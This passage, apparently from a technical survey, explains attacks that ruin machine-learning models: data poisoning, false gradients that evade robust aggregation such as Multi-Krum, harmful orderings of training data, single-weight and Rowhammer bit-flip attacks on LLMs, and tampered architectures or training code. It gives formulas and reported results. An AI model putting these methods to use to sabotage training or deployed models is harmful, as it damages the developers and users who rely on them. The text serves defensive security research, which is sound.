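Poison equal to 0.33% of the clean data reduced accuracy after five epochs to about 86–88% in most cases, compared with 96% for clean training. But Li and colleagues ran each condition only once, and some of the networks recovered during those five epochs. Adding ten times as many poison images, spread over all ten digits, left accuracy close to normal by the end. A network that stopped recognising a single digit would also lose about nine or ten points, so overall accuracy doesn't show whether the poison damaged one digit or all of them.

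The early attacks were too weak to show how much poison deep networks can withstand. Deep networks do seem to have some resistance, because none of these attacks brings one near chance-level accuracy with a few percent of poison. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) reports reaching chance level with as little as 1%, but in a worst-case scenario where the poison mimics malicious gradients. This is much easier for an attacker who can renew the poison at every training step.

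### Poisoning the last layer of a pretrained network

Many developers no longer train a whole network. They take one that somebody else has trained on a large collection of images, keep its parameters fixed, and use it as a feature extractor, which turns each image into a list of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. They then train only a linear classifier on these numbers, which takes far less labelled data.

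When the victim uses a pre-trained feature extractor, the part left to train is essentially logistic regression with several classes, so the attacker's problem is more like the simple cases. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with poison equal to 3% of the clean data. They used one extractor trained on the CIFAR-10 images without labels and another trained on ImageNet.

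| Attack, ε = 3% | Extractor trained on CIFAR-10 | Extractor trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 89.7% | 93.0% |
| Loss from gradient cancelling, any pixel values | 29.5 points | 39.4 points |
| Loss from gradient cancelling, images close to clean ones | 2.5 points | 4.4 points |
| Loss from feature matching, images fairly close to clean ones | 12.4 points | 33.5 points |

Without restrictions on the poisoned images, gradient cancelling did more damage than it had done to a fully trained ResNet-18. However, the images looked like noise, and on CIFAR-10 their pixel values were about 100 times larger than normal. When the images had to stay close to clean ones, most of the damage disappeared.

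To find out where the difficulty lay, Lu, Yang and colleagues skipped the images and computed poisoned features directly. This worked almost as well as overwriting the classifier's parameters. With the CIFAR-10 extractor, the poisoned features lowered accuracy by 36.6 points, and overwriting the parameters lowered it by 36.7. The linear classifier therefore has little resistance of its own, and the hard part is finding a normal-looking image that the extractor turns into the right features.

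Feature matching first computes the poisoned features, then picks the clean image whose features are closest to each one and alters that image to bring its features closer still. The attacker chooses how strongly to penalise changes to the image, and a stricter penalty makes the poison harder to notice but less damaging. With the ImageNet extractor, a stricter penalty than the one in the table reduced the loss from 33.5 to 21.5 points. Even then, some of the poisoned images stood out, and about 10% had abnormally large pixel values.

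All of these attacks assume that the attacker knows the victim's model and training data. This is a strong assumption for a network that a company trains privately, but it's more plausible for a pretrained extractor, because developers often download a public one that an attacker can download too. The ImageNet extractor in these experiments, for example, came from a public code repository.

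## How training can be made to diverge or stall

Most of the attacks described so far let training finish but spoil the result. An attacker who can interfere during training may be able to keep it from converging. The easiest way is to send false gradients instead of data, which is possible when several participants train a model together.

### One false gradient

In federated learning, a server sends the current parameters to the participants. Each participant computes a gradient on its own data and sends back only the gradient, and the server updates the model with the average gradient. The data stays with the participants, so the server can't check whether a gradient came from real examples.

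Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single participant can then make the average anything they like. ("Byzantine" is a computer scientists' term for a participant that may behave in any way at all, because of an attack or just a fault.) With n participants, the attacker sends:

false gradient = n · (the average the attacker wants) − (sum of the other gradients)

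Suppose 99 honest participants all send the same gradient g:

| False gradient | Average of all 100 | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| −199g | −g | The loss rises |
| −99g | 0 | The model stops changing |
| −9g | 0.9g | Progress is 10% slower |

The earlier toy example with the loss w² shows what the first two do. With a step size of 0.25, honest training halves w at every step. If the attacker reverses the average, each step multiplies w by 1.5. Starting from w = 1, w is about 58 after ten steps and the loss is over 3,300, so training diverges even though the step size was safe. If the attacker cancels the average, w stays at 1 for as long as the attack lasts.

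The attacker doesn't have to see the other participants' gradients. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker who works out their previous gradients from how the shared parameters changed, and assumes the next ones will be similar.

A gradient 199 times as long as everyone else's is easy to spot, and the server could shrink any gradient that is longer than normal. Attackers would then need more than half of the participants to reverse the average if all the honest gradients were the same, but they can need far fewer when honest gradients disagree, as they usually do. Suppose each honest gradient has a length of 1, but they point in such different directions that their average has a length of only 0.1. If 10% of participants are attackers and send gradients of length 1 in the direction opposite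 to that average, the overall average is 0.9 · 0.1 − 0.1 · 1 = −0.01, which points the wrong way even though no gradient was unusually long.

### Replacing the average

Robust aggregation replaces the plain average of the gradients with a rule that limits the effect of extreme ones. Blanchard and colleagues showed that one obvious rule, using the gradient with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, works against one attacker but not against two who cooperate.

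For example, suppose a model has one parameter, eight honest participants send the gradient 1, and two attackers send −17 and −1. The average of all ten is −1. The server picks −1 because its total squared distance from the other gradients is 288, compared with 328 for each honest gradient. The first attacker's gradient isn't picked, but it moves the average towards the second attacker's.

Blanchard and colleagues' solution, Krum, ignores distant gradients when it measures closeness. If the server is set to tolerate up to f attackers among n participants, Krum scores each gradient by its total squared distance to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and the server uses the gradient with the lowest score. In the example, Krum counts six neighbours. The honest gradients each score 0, the gradient of −1 scores 24, and the gradient of −17 scores 1,876, so the server uses an honest gradient.

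Krum uses only one gradient and wastes the work of all the other participants. Multi-Krum computes the same scores but averages several of the lowest-scoring gradients. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, note that practitioners prefer it, and they calculated how far attackers can move its result away from the honest average. They measure this against the spread of the honest gradients, meaning their typical distance from their own average. With 100 participants, 10 of them attackers, their formulas give these worst cases:

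| Rule | Largest possible shift, as a multiple of the honest spread |
|---|---|
| Krum | Between 1.1 and 2.6 |
| Multi-Krum, averaging 90 gradients | Between 0.7 and 1.6 |
| Any rule at all | At least 0.35 |

Attackers can shift a plain average of the gradients by any amount. Multi-Krum is a big improvement because it limits the shift, but no rule can remove the attackers' influence. If the spread of the honest gradients is ten times as long as their average, a shift of 0.7 times the spread is seven times as long as the gradient that training needs.

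The original guarantee for Krum also depends on the accuracy of the honest gradients. Blanchard and colleagues proved that the chosen gradient points roughly downhill if these are accurate enough and there are more than 2f + 2 participants, where f is the number of attackers. With 100 participants and 10 attackers, their formula requires the typical error of an honest gradient to be less than about 5% of the true gradient's length. Large batches make this easier to achieve, since quadrupling the batch size halves the error. But the true gradient shrinks as training approaches a minimum, so the guarantee is likely to lapse towards the end of training even if it held at the start.

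### Small shifts that pass the filter

Attackers can exploit this disagreement by staying inside the normal range. *A Little Is Enough* (2019), by Gilad Baruch, Moran Baruch and Yoav Goldberg, reported that limited changes to many parameters' gradients got past all the defences of the time. The attackers estimate the average and standard deviation of the honest gradients for each parameter, then all send the average minus z standard deviations, with z small enough to avoid detection.

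A rule based on distances fails here because it rates the false gradients as more normal than the honest ones. Honest gradients differ from their average in more or less random directions, so the squared distance between two of them is typically 2 times the squared spread. The squared distance between a false gradient and an honest one is typically only (1 + z²) times the squared spread, which is 1.25 times when z = 0.5. The false gradients are also identical to each other, which improves their scores further.

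The shift is small in each parameter but adds up across all of them. In a network with 1.6 million parameters that all vary equally, shifting each by one standard deviation produces a total shift about 1,265 standard deviations long. The shift can also point in the same direction at every step, while honest participants' errors largely cancel out over time.

Bouaziz and colleagues tested three kinds of gradient attack on a small convolutional network of about this size, training on CIFAR-10. With a plain average, attackers who sent 1% of the gradients kept accuracy at the chance level of 10%, whichever attack they used. The next table shows the best validation accuracy when the server used Multi-Krum, set to tolerate up to 10% attackers:

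| What the attack does to the average | 1% attackers | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses it | 65.1% | 63.2% | 33.7% | 10.1% |
| Turns it at a right angle, to stall training | 65.1% | 65.3% | 65.9% | 10.0% |
| Shifts it slightly in every parameter | 41.7% | 15.0% | 10.4% | 9.9% |

Multi-Krum stopped the cruder attacks almost completely when attackers made up 5% or less, but the small shifts did serious damage even at 1%. At 20%, twice the share it was set to tolerate, it failed against all three attacks. A server that relies on Multi-Krum alone is therefore vulnerable to attackers who know about it.

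### When data can replace false gradients

Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that in some systems, an attacker who only supplies data can lead the model to the same places as one who sends gradients directly. Supplying data seems like a much weaker attack because the attacker can't simply send a gradient such as −199g and has to find data that produces it.

They study federated learning in which each user has a personal model and all the users share a global one. Training minimises every user's own loss plus a penalty for the distance between each personal model and the global model. Each personal model therefore pulls the global model towards itself. The proof turns false gradients into data in two steps:

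1. Suppose the attacker's gradients settle on a fixed value and lead the global model to a target. A fixed personal model, placed at the right distance, would pull equally hard in the same direction, so the attacker can report such a model instead.
2. The attacker then makes up examples and labels them with this false personal model. With enough of them, ordinary training on the attacker's device produces the false model, and the attacker can follow the rules from then on.

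The first step needs a constant learning rate and a convex loss, which has no local minima worse than the global one. The second needs a system in which any user with enough data ends up with the personal model that the data describes, whatever the other users do. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that linear and logistic regression meet this condition. Deep networks generally don't, because swapping two neurons changes a network's parameters but not its answers, so no single set of parameters is the right one to recover. The theory still applies to a last layer trained on top of fixed features, as in the attacks on pretrained extractors.

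The theorem covers only false gradients that converge, so it shows that data can lead such a model to any bad endpoint these gradients can reach, but not that data can make training diverge. It also doesn't limit how much data this takes. For linear regression, a single example is always enough, but its input has to grow in proportion to the number of users, and its label in proportion to the square of that number. With many users, a simple check for extreme values would catch the example.

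In an experiment on MNIST, ten honest users had 6,000 images each, and the attacker wanted the model to label every digit as the next one up, and 9 as 0, which would reduce its accuracy to zero. The attacker succeeded with 2,000 examples, or 3.3% of the clean data. Gradient cancelling did far less damage to logistic regression with a similar amount of poison, and the model still classified 69% of the digits correctly.

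The likely reason is the penalty. It grows with the square of the distance, so a personal model twice as far away pulls twice as hard, and one user with an extreme model can outweigh ten with normal ones. When Farhadkhani and colleagues replaced the squared distance with the plain distance, every user's pull had the same upper limit, and the false-gradient version of the attack failed. (The 2,000 examples also included pixel values that no normal image has. A version with valid pixels worked equally well but needed much more data.)

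### Images that mimic false gradients

The convex theorem leaves open whether data can make a deep network diverge. Bouaziz and colleagues tested this directly in the version of their study published in December 2025. Poisoners normally prepare their data once, while participants who send gradients can react at every step. To make the comparison fair, the researchers let the poisoner react at every step too, as in the labels-only attack described earlier. The attacker sees the network's current weights but not the clean examples in the next batch, and has a separate collection of similar images. At each step, the attacker:

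1. uses these images to estimate the honest gradient,
2. computes a false gradient, as in one of the three attacks above,
3. adjusts a set of poisoned images until their gradients resemble the false one as closely as possible, keeping every pixel value valid,
4. adds them to the next batch.

The third step uses a technique from privacy research, where an attacker reconstructs a private image from the gradient it produced. A matching image is known to exist in that setting but may not exist here, because a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 numbers to adjust and the network has 1.6 million parameters.

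Good enough matches did exist for the small-shift attack. When poison made up 1% of each batch (λ = 1%) and training used plain gradient descent, three out of four runs diverged. The other two attacks only slowed training slightly at that level. With Multi-Krum set to tolerate 10% attackers, the server still accepted over 90% of the small-shift images at λ = 5%, and accuracy fell sharply. But attacks didn't always succeed when their poison was accepted, and Multi-Krum still made the network more robust overall, though it slightly lowered accuracy.

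The attack's images didn't have to look like photographs, and the attack became weaker when the researchers required each image to stay very close to a real one. Developers also lose less if they keep the best earlier version of the model.

### What changes with Adam

Most developers of large networks use Adam or something similar instead of plain gradient descent, and with Adam the same small network never collapsed under data poisoning. It did take much longer to train. These are the results for images that imitate a reversed gradient:

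| Poison in each batch (λ) | Epoch with the best accuracy | Best validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 67.1% |
| 1% | 5 | 66.4% |
| 5% | 7 | 66.5% |
| 10% | 19 | 63.6% |
| 20% | 34 | 61.2% |

Adam divides each parameter's recent average gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients. If every gradient became a thousand times larger and stayed that way, the steps would hardly change. Bouaziz and colleagues say this is why training can't diverge as abruptly with Adam as with plain gradient descent.

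Adam doesn't correct the direction of the gradient, though. When the attackers sent false gradients directly, a 1% share was enough to hold the network at chance level even with Adam. The poisoned images failed because they couldn't imitate the false gradients well enough, and better images might succeed. Bouaziz and colleagues found some evidence for this when they trained a small vision transformer, a more recent type of image network, with an optimiser like Adam. Two of the three attacks made it useless, but only when a large share of the training data was poisoned.

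An attacker may find it worthwhile just to slow training down. At λ = 20%, the network needed about eight times as many epochs to reach its best accuracy, which was still six points lower. For a large model, eight times as much computation could cost more than the developer will pay. However, an attacker would find it extremely difficult to supply a fifth of a large model's training data and revise it at every step.

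Bouaziz and colleagues call this "an impractical threat model for now". An attacker who sees the weights at every step is probably either a participant in shared training or an intruder, and an intruder might have easier ways to ruin the model. The researchers suggest that an attacker could instead use a substitute model or poison the data less often, but they haven't tested either. Their method also takes so much computation that they tried it only on small networks.

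### How exposed real systems are

These attacks are most plausible in federated learning, because participants receive the model's weights and send back updates in every round they join. Some researchers think the danger is exaggerated even there. In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues evaluate poisoning in production systems and conclude that gradient attacks are unrealistic there and that data poisoning does only limited harm. Others have pointed out that the participants are often machines owned by organisations that trust each other.

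The size of the system also matters, but it doesn't protect a plain average. Suppose a service has a million phones, an attacker controls 1,000 of them (0.1%), and the server picks 100 phones at random for each round. The attacker then has at least one phone in about 10% of rounds. With a plain average, one phone in one round is enough to wreck the model. If the server limits every gradient to a normal length, that phone can move the average by only about a hundredth of a normal gradient, and in most rounds the attacker can't move it at all. There is therefore much less reason for alarm about large systems with such a limit than about systems without one.

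Farhadkhani and colleagues reply that trusting the machines isn't enough, because users supply the data on them. Facebook removed billions of fake accounts in 2019, and the equivalence theorem shows that fake data can sometimes have the same effect as a false gradient. They also derive a limit on any defence. If 10 of 100 users are malicious, no learning method can guarantee that the distance between the shared model and the average of the honest users' models will be less than one ninth of the largest distance between two honest users' models. This limit matters most when honest users disagree a lot, for example about which posts are offensive. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, and a model slightly off the honest average may still be usable.

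The 2025 results from Bouaziz and colleagues strengthen one side of this argument by extending the threat from convex models to neural networks. The researchers also argue that attackers could realistically supply much more than a fraction of a percent of the data, because bots run an estimated 5% to 15% of Twitter accounts. That comparison is somewhat weak, because those bots belong to many people with different aims, none of whom receives the model's weights before each post. No study discussed here shows anyone making a production model diverge.

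### True examples in a harmful order

Stochastic gradient descent relies on random sampling to make each batch roughly represent the whole dataset. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker who controls the order of the examples can prevent a network from learning, even if every example is genuine and correctly labelled.

A model with a single number w shows how this works. Suppose the training set has 50 zeros and 50 ones, and each step moves w towards one example by a fraction η of the distance. The best value is 0.5, and w starts there. After one pass through the data, it ends up here:

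| Order of the examples | w with η = 0.1 | w with η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating, starting with 0 | 0.53 | 0.500 |
| All the zeros, then all the ones | 0.99 | 0.501 |
| All the ones, then all the zeros | 0.005 | 0.499 |

With the larger step size, the model forgets the first half of the data while it learns the second, but with the smaller one, the order of the data hardly matters. Shumailov and colleagues derive the same pattern for networks in general. Over one epoch, the main effect of the gradients is proportional to the step size η and doesn't depend on their order, while the order-dependent part grows with η².

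Their attacker doesn't need to see the victim's network. During the first epoch, the attacker records the data and trains a substitute network on it. After that, the attacker sorts the examples by how badly the substitute handles them, for example from easiest to hardest. The attacker can either sort whole batches or sort the individual examples and form new batches from them. The researchers tried four sorting patterns on two image collections and a set of news articles:

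| Dataset | Accuracy, random order | Whole batches sorted | Examples sorted into new batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 78–80% | 26–31% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 75.6% | 51–54% | 18–31% |
| AGNews (news articles) | 90.9% | 90–92% | 57–89% |

Sorting the individual examples does more damage because each batch then contains only easy or only hard examples, so its gradient doesn't represent the dataset. For the two image collections, even the low figures in the last column overstate how well the models performed under attack, because they come from the end of the first epoch, before the attacker had changed anything. In almost all later epochs, the networks were close to random guessing.

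The results for whole batches are less convincing. A second version of the experiment resampled the training data every epoch, and sorting whole batches lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by less than two percentage points. Most of the original drop therefore probably came from repeating the same batches, not from their order. Sorting individual examples severely reduced accuracy in both versions. The CIFAR-10 runs also used Adam with a learning rate of 0.1, 100 times the usual default, and a high rate makes the order matter more. But the attack also worked in the CIFAR-100 runs, which used plain gradient descent with a more ordinary rate.

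Brief interference with training can lower accuracy long afterwards. When Shumailov and colleagues interfered only in the tenth epoch, accuracy in one case was still about three points lower at epoch 100. They class this kind of delay as an availability attack and the collapse of accuracy to random guessing as an integrity attack, but that collapse also makes a classifier unusable.

To control the order of the training examples, an attacker has to get into the software that picks them, the storage system, the operating system or even the disk. This requires much more access than supplying some of the data. But removing suspect examples won't stop the attack, because it doesn't add any.

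When the attacker has less control, the effect is much smaller. Li and colleagues chose up to 100 of MNIST's 60,000 training images and placed them at the start of training, in an order meant to push down the weights of one layer. After five epochs, accuracy was 95.0% instead of 95.9%. They ran this only once, so the difference could be partly due to chance.

### Dead neurons and bad starting weights

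Li and colleagues chose this order to create dead neurons: rectified linear units that, as described earlier, get stuck at zero and stop learning.

An attacker can create dead neurons before training begins. Developers normally start with random weights and choose their variance carefully, but rarely check how the weights are arranged. Grosse, Trost and colleagues (2019), in *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning*, rearranged the starting weights without changing any of their values. This lowered accuracy and made training take longer, whatever the training data.

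Suppose two rectified units each receive four inputs from an earlier rectified layer, so no input is negative. Of their eight weights, four are +1 and four are −1. If each unit gets two of each, both can respond to some inputs and not to others. If an attacker instead gives all the positive weights to one unit and all the negative weights to the other, the second unit always outputs zero, provided its bias isn't positive. The mean and variance of the eight weights don't change, so checking those statistics would not reveal the attack.

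If this happens to every unit in a layer, no information about the input gets through, so the network gives the same answer to everything. With ten equally common classes, the best it can do is give each class a probability of 10%, which keeps the loss at about 2.30. Training looks stalled to a developer watching the loss, but strictly it has converged on a useless model, since the gradient is zero. Grosse and colleagues' attack is less extreme, reducing the network's capacity. It requires control over the starting weights, which someone who only supplies data doesn't have.

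Li and colleagues tried to get around that requirement with the 200 poisoned images they added to MNIST, since the victim's network had normal starting weights. To make the images, they damaged a local copy of the network, either with their ordering attack or by rearranging its weights much as Grosse and colleagues did. They tried both methods with each of the ten digits, and 17 of the 20 runs ended at the 86–88% accuracy reported earlier.

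The other three runs ended at or near normal accuracy. In one of them, accuracy rose from 86–87% after four epochs to about 94–95% in the fifth, so more of the networks might have recovered with longer training. Li and colleagues didn't measure how many neurons had died, so it isn't clear that dead neurons caused the damage.

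## Changing the parameters, architecture or training code directly

An attacker who can rearrange a network's starting weights already has access to the developer's systems, and can ruin a model directly more easily than by waiting for bad training to ruin it. The attacker can overwrite the trained parameters, alter the architecture or change the code that trains the next version.

### What an intruder can reach

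A model is usually stored as a collection of files. The training code reads examples from a data store and settings from a configuration file, then writes the parameters to disk. Developers often keep finished models in a registry, from which other programs download them. To run the model, a machine copies the parameters from disk into memory. An intruder might reach any of these places, and an insider may already have access to several.

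RAND's *Model Manipulation* groups the ways an attacker can gain access to a model into four categories. An attacker can compromise part of the supply chain, such as a model the developer downloads. An insider can misuse access to the systems where developers build or run the model. An outsider can get in through stolen credentials, a misconfigured system or weak isolation between users. An attacker can also tamper with the process that builds and packages the model. RAND rates the difficulty of these attacks as moderate and their consequences as high. It says attacks have become easier because many people now download models from open repositories without being able to check their origin.

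The US nonprofit MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its general entry for this kind of attack, *Manipulate AI Model*, covers changes to a model's weights or architecture, and malware that runs when somebody loads the model. A narrower entry, *Poison AI Model*, lists "general performance degradation" as one possible aim. MITRE calls the resulting model poisoned even if nobody changed the training data, which is a broader use of the word than in most poisoning research.

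A registry is an especially good target because one altered file can damage many systems. MITRE's *AI Artifacts* makes this point about malware hidden in shared models and data, and the point applies equally to a model with ruined weights.

### Why a small change can do so much damage

A training example affects a model only through its gradient, which the training code averages with many others and multiplies by a small step size. A direct change to a parameter skips this averaging and scaling, and most networks use each parameter for nearly every input.

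How much a parameter changes when one bit is flipped depends on which bit it is. A common 16-bit format uses one bit for the sign, five for the exponent (which sets the number's rough size) and ten for its digits. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) gives the example of a weight of 0.5. Flipping the lowest digit bit changes it to 0.500488, flipping the sign bit changes it to −0.5, and flipping the top exponent bit changes it to 32,768. Flipping the top exponent bit multiplies any ordinary weight between −1 and 1 by 65,536.

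A bigger change doesn't always do more harm, though. After one training step, the earlier classifier for five points on a line had a weight of 0.8 and a bias of −0.1, and it got all five points right. Here is what happens when one of its bits flips:

| Bit flipped | New value | Points classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest digit bit of the weight | about 0.8 | 5 of 5 |
| Top exponent bit of the weight | about 52,000 | 5 of 5 |
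| Top exponent bit of the bias | about −6,600 | 3 of 5 |
| Sign bit of the weight | −0.8 | 1 of 5 |

The huge weight does no harm because it only makes the classifier more confident in predictions that were already right. The huge bias makes it output 0 for every input below about 8,000. A very large weight is more dangerous in a deep network, because its output passes to later layers and outweighs the other values there.

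### Moving many parameters at once

An attacker who can overwrite the whole file can change many parameters at once, rather than single bits. In gradient-based parameter corruption, the attacker uses the gradient, which training normally uses to lower the loss, to move the parameters in a direction that raises it, up to a chosen limit.

Lu and colleagues' comparison of direct parameter changes with data poisoning, described earlier for one MNIST network, covered three models and two sizes of change. A change of size 1 is as large as the whole set of parameters. The poisoned data in the last column amounted to 3% of the clean data, and the figure in brackets is how far this data moved the parameters.

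| Model | Clean accuracy | Direct change, size 0.5 | Direct change, size 1 | Retrained with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.4% | 69.8% | 21.5% | 89.6% (2.45) |
| Small neural network | 98.0% | 76.5% | 31.1% | 96.5% (0.55) |
| Small convolutional network | 99.1% | 73.2% | 13.0% | 98.0% (0.74) |

The drop from 99.1% to 13.0% is the most striking result, but an attacker who can change the parameters that much doesn't need gradients to cause a similar drop. Setting every parameter to zero is also a change of size 1, and it makes the model give every input the same answer, which is right about 10% of the time.

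A direct change of size 0.5 lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 26 percentage points, while the poison moved the parameters further and lowered it by only one. For logistic regression, the poison moved the parameters almost five times as far as the direct change but did only about an eighth of the damage. The direction of a change therefore matters more than its size. Someone who can write to the parameters can choose any direction, while a poisoner is limited to those that training on the data allows.

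### One weight among billions

Changing a single parameter can severely damage a large language model, even though the model has billions of them. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that setting one particular weight in Llama-7B to zero lowered its average score on seven tests from 70.1% to 35.1%. Guessing would score about 29% on average, because some of the tests have only two possible answers. On a test where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, its score fell from 73.5% to 0.5%.

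Removing the 7,000 largest other weights instead, some of them larger than the critical one, only lowered the average score to 69.2%.

The critical weight sits in an early layer, where it multiplies an input that is already fairly large. Skip connections carry the resulting enormous value through the rest of the network, whatever the prompt. Without this value, the model gives far too much probability to common words such as "the". Given the text "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. Losing the value explains only part of the damage, because restoring it by hand recovered about 42% of the lost score.

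Most of the models that Yu, Wang and colleagues examined had no more than three such weights, and none had more than six. The weights were in the same places in versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions. An attacker who knows which public model a product is based on may therefore know where these weights are without studying the product.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, checked these results on ten models. For five, they used the published positions of the critical weights, and setting those weights to zero ruined text prediction. For the other five, they looked for critical weights by size alone and found no effect. They conclude that the phenomenon isn't universal, but the five negative results may only mean that their search missed the critical weights. The original study located these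 weights by the enormous values they produce, and had already found that size doesn't identify them reliably.

The damage can also be hard to see on a multiple-choice test. Removing the critical weights from the model OLMo-7B raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 9.6 to about 42,000, but its accuracy on a test with four options per question fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. A developer who relied on that test might think the model was only a little worse, although it had lost most of its ability to write.

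Subramanian and colleagues' main experiment suggests how a small change to training code could have a similar effect. They trained OLMo-1B further but let only its 100 largest weights change. Training loss went down, but test accuracy fell from 61% to 25%, which is chance level. Training 4,096 of the largest weights was no better. When they instead trained 4,096 weights chosen at random from the same layers, accuracy rose to 64%. They were studying efficient training methods, not sabotage, but a tampered list of which weights to train could presumably do the same harm while the training loss still fell as expected.

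### Flipping bits in memory

An attacker may be able to change a model's parameters without permission to write to them. Ordinary computer memory stores each bit as electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Reading one row repeatedly makes charge leak from neighbouring rows, and if enough leaks, some of their bits flip. Security researchers call this Rowhammer. The attacker only needs to run a program on the same hardware as the victim, which can happen when several customers share a machine in a data centre.

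Researchers had known about Rowhammer on ordinary processors for over a decade before Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, demonstrated it on a separate graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most large models. They found eight bits they could flip in the part of an NVIDIA A6000's memory that they tested, and used four of them, one at a time, against five image networks trained on ImageNet. Two of the four lined up with the top exponent bit of a weight. Flipping one of these reduced the accuracy of ResNet50, a 50-layer network, from 80.26% to 0.08%, and flipping the other reduced it to 0.02%. Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes gets about 0.1% right. The other two lined up with bits that store a weight's digits, and flipping them never lowered any network's accuracy by as much as a tenth of a percentage point.

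These figures are the worst of 50 attempts, each on a different weight, but eight attempts were enough on average to destroy more than 99% of a network's accuracy. A more serious limitation is that error correction was switched off. It repairs single flipped bits but slows the processor somewhat, and some cloud customers turn it off. Lin and colleagues also found no flips on two other NVIDIA processors, the A100 and the RTX 3080.

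*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, weakened the first of these limits. The attack produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation processors, compared with about 16 in the 2025 attack. With so many flips, two sometimes land in the same small block of memory, and error correction can detect such a pair but not repair it. The processor then stops all its work and needs a reset. On an A6000 with error correction on, this happened about once an hour. Recovery can take up to 20 minutes on a cloud system, so the processor could be out of service about a quarter of the time.

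Crashing the processor makes the model unavailable without changing it, so it is more like overloading a server than attacking the model. But the same team also used bit flips to gain full control of the machine, even with error correction on, and someone with that control could change the model in any of the other ways.

### How much the attacker has to know

Random bit flips usually don't make a model unusable. *Rotated Robustness*, a 2026 study of a defence against bit flips, reports 500 trials that each flipped about three in every 10,000 bits of the main weights of OPT-125M, a small language model. In most trials, the model still predicted text about as well as before, but in 26 (5.2%) it failed badly.

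An attacker who can choose which bit to flip can ruin a language model by flipping only one. Guo and colleagues looked for such flips that also kept the changed weight within the normal range for its layer, so that a search for extreme values would not find it. One flip lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge with four options per question, from 68% to 0%. Guessing would get 25%, so the model probably no longer produced anything the test could accept as an answer. Single flips had similar effects on models from the Qwen and Gemma families.

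Guo and colleagues tested the attack under conditions that favoured the attacker. They assumed that the attacker had full access to the model and could flip exactly the bit they chose, whereas Rowhammer can flip bits only in the few memory cells that happen to be weak. They also measured accuracy on only 100 questions and reported the best of three runs.

*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that avoids both requirements. Developers often store weights as 8-bit integers to save memory. This also limits the damage from a flipped bit, since the value can move by at most half its range. But a small part of the model, such as the biases of an image network, usually stays in a 32-bit format. In an 18-layer image network, a random flip in one of these 32-bit parts lowered accuracy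 by a median of 75 percentage points, while a random flip in the 8-bit weights had a median effect of zero.

The attacker can therefore target the high-precision parts and accept any bit flip there, without knowing any parameter values, but must still work out the model's architecture. On a real machine with standard protection against Rowhammer, this attack brought six image and audio networks and four language models close to chance level. The least affected was ResNet50, whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 96.1% to 13.4%. Always guessing the most common class in the test sample would give 11.2%.

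It isn't clear how many real systems are exposed. The attacker's program has to run on the same machine as the model, and many companies don't share their machines with strangers. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) describes a related weakness in vLLM, a program for running language models. It involves flips in the memory that stores the beginning of a prompt for reuse, where an error affects only requests that begin the same way. vLLM's maintainers turned down the proposed fix because they thought the threat implausible in current deployments.

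### Altered layers and added operations

An attacker can also change how a model uses its parameters without changing the parameters themselves. MITRE's *Modify AI Model Architecture* covers adding or removing layers and adding operations before or after the model. These changes can lower the model's accuracy, stop it from predicting some classes, or increase the computation it needs.

Suppose a digit classifier ends by choosing the class with the highest score. If someone adds an operation that moves every answer up by one, so that 3 becomes 4 and 9 becomes 0, a classifier that was 99% accurate gets at most 1% right. If the operation instead multiplies all ten scores by zero, the model can't tell the digits apart and its accuracy falls to about 10%. In both cases the trained parameters are unchanged, so comparing them with the originals would not reveal the problem.

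Removing a layer has less predictable effects. Each layer is trained on the output of the one before it, so the layer after the removed one receives inputs unlike those it received in training. The model may still work if the removed layer made only a small adjustment, but it may not run at all if that layer changed the number of values passed on.

Added operations can also make a model too slow to use without changing its answers. If someone inserts a calculation that takes as long as the whole model and discards the result, accuracy stays the same but every answer takes twice as long, so a service that could handle 100 requests a second can handle only 50. This resembles a sponge attack, but it slows down everyone's requests and continues after the attacker has left. Changing the parameters can have a similar effect. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) describes bit flips that make certain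 language models generate text in an endless loop. The flipped bits are in the routers, which select the sections of the network that process each token.

Changes to training code or its settings affect the next model trained, not one that already exists. The code sets the step size, the order of the training examples and the starting weights, and each of these can ruin a run, as shown earlier. Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) found in *(A)iSpy* that malicious code hidden in third-party training software can disrupt training while it is running.

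### The ByteDance case

The best-known public accusation of this kind concerns an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In October 2024, people on Chinese social media claimed that the intern had injected code and altered parameters in the company's training system. They put the damage at up to $10 million, according to Rogelberg's (2024) Fortune article, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*. Some claimed that the intern had sat in meetings about the problem while pretending to know nothing.

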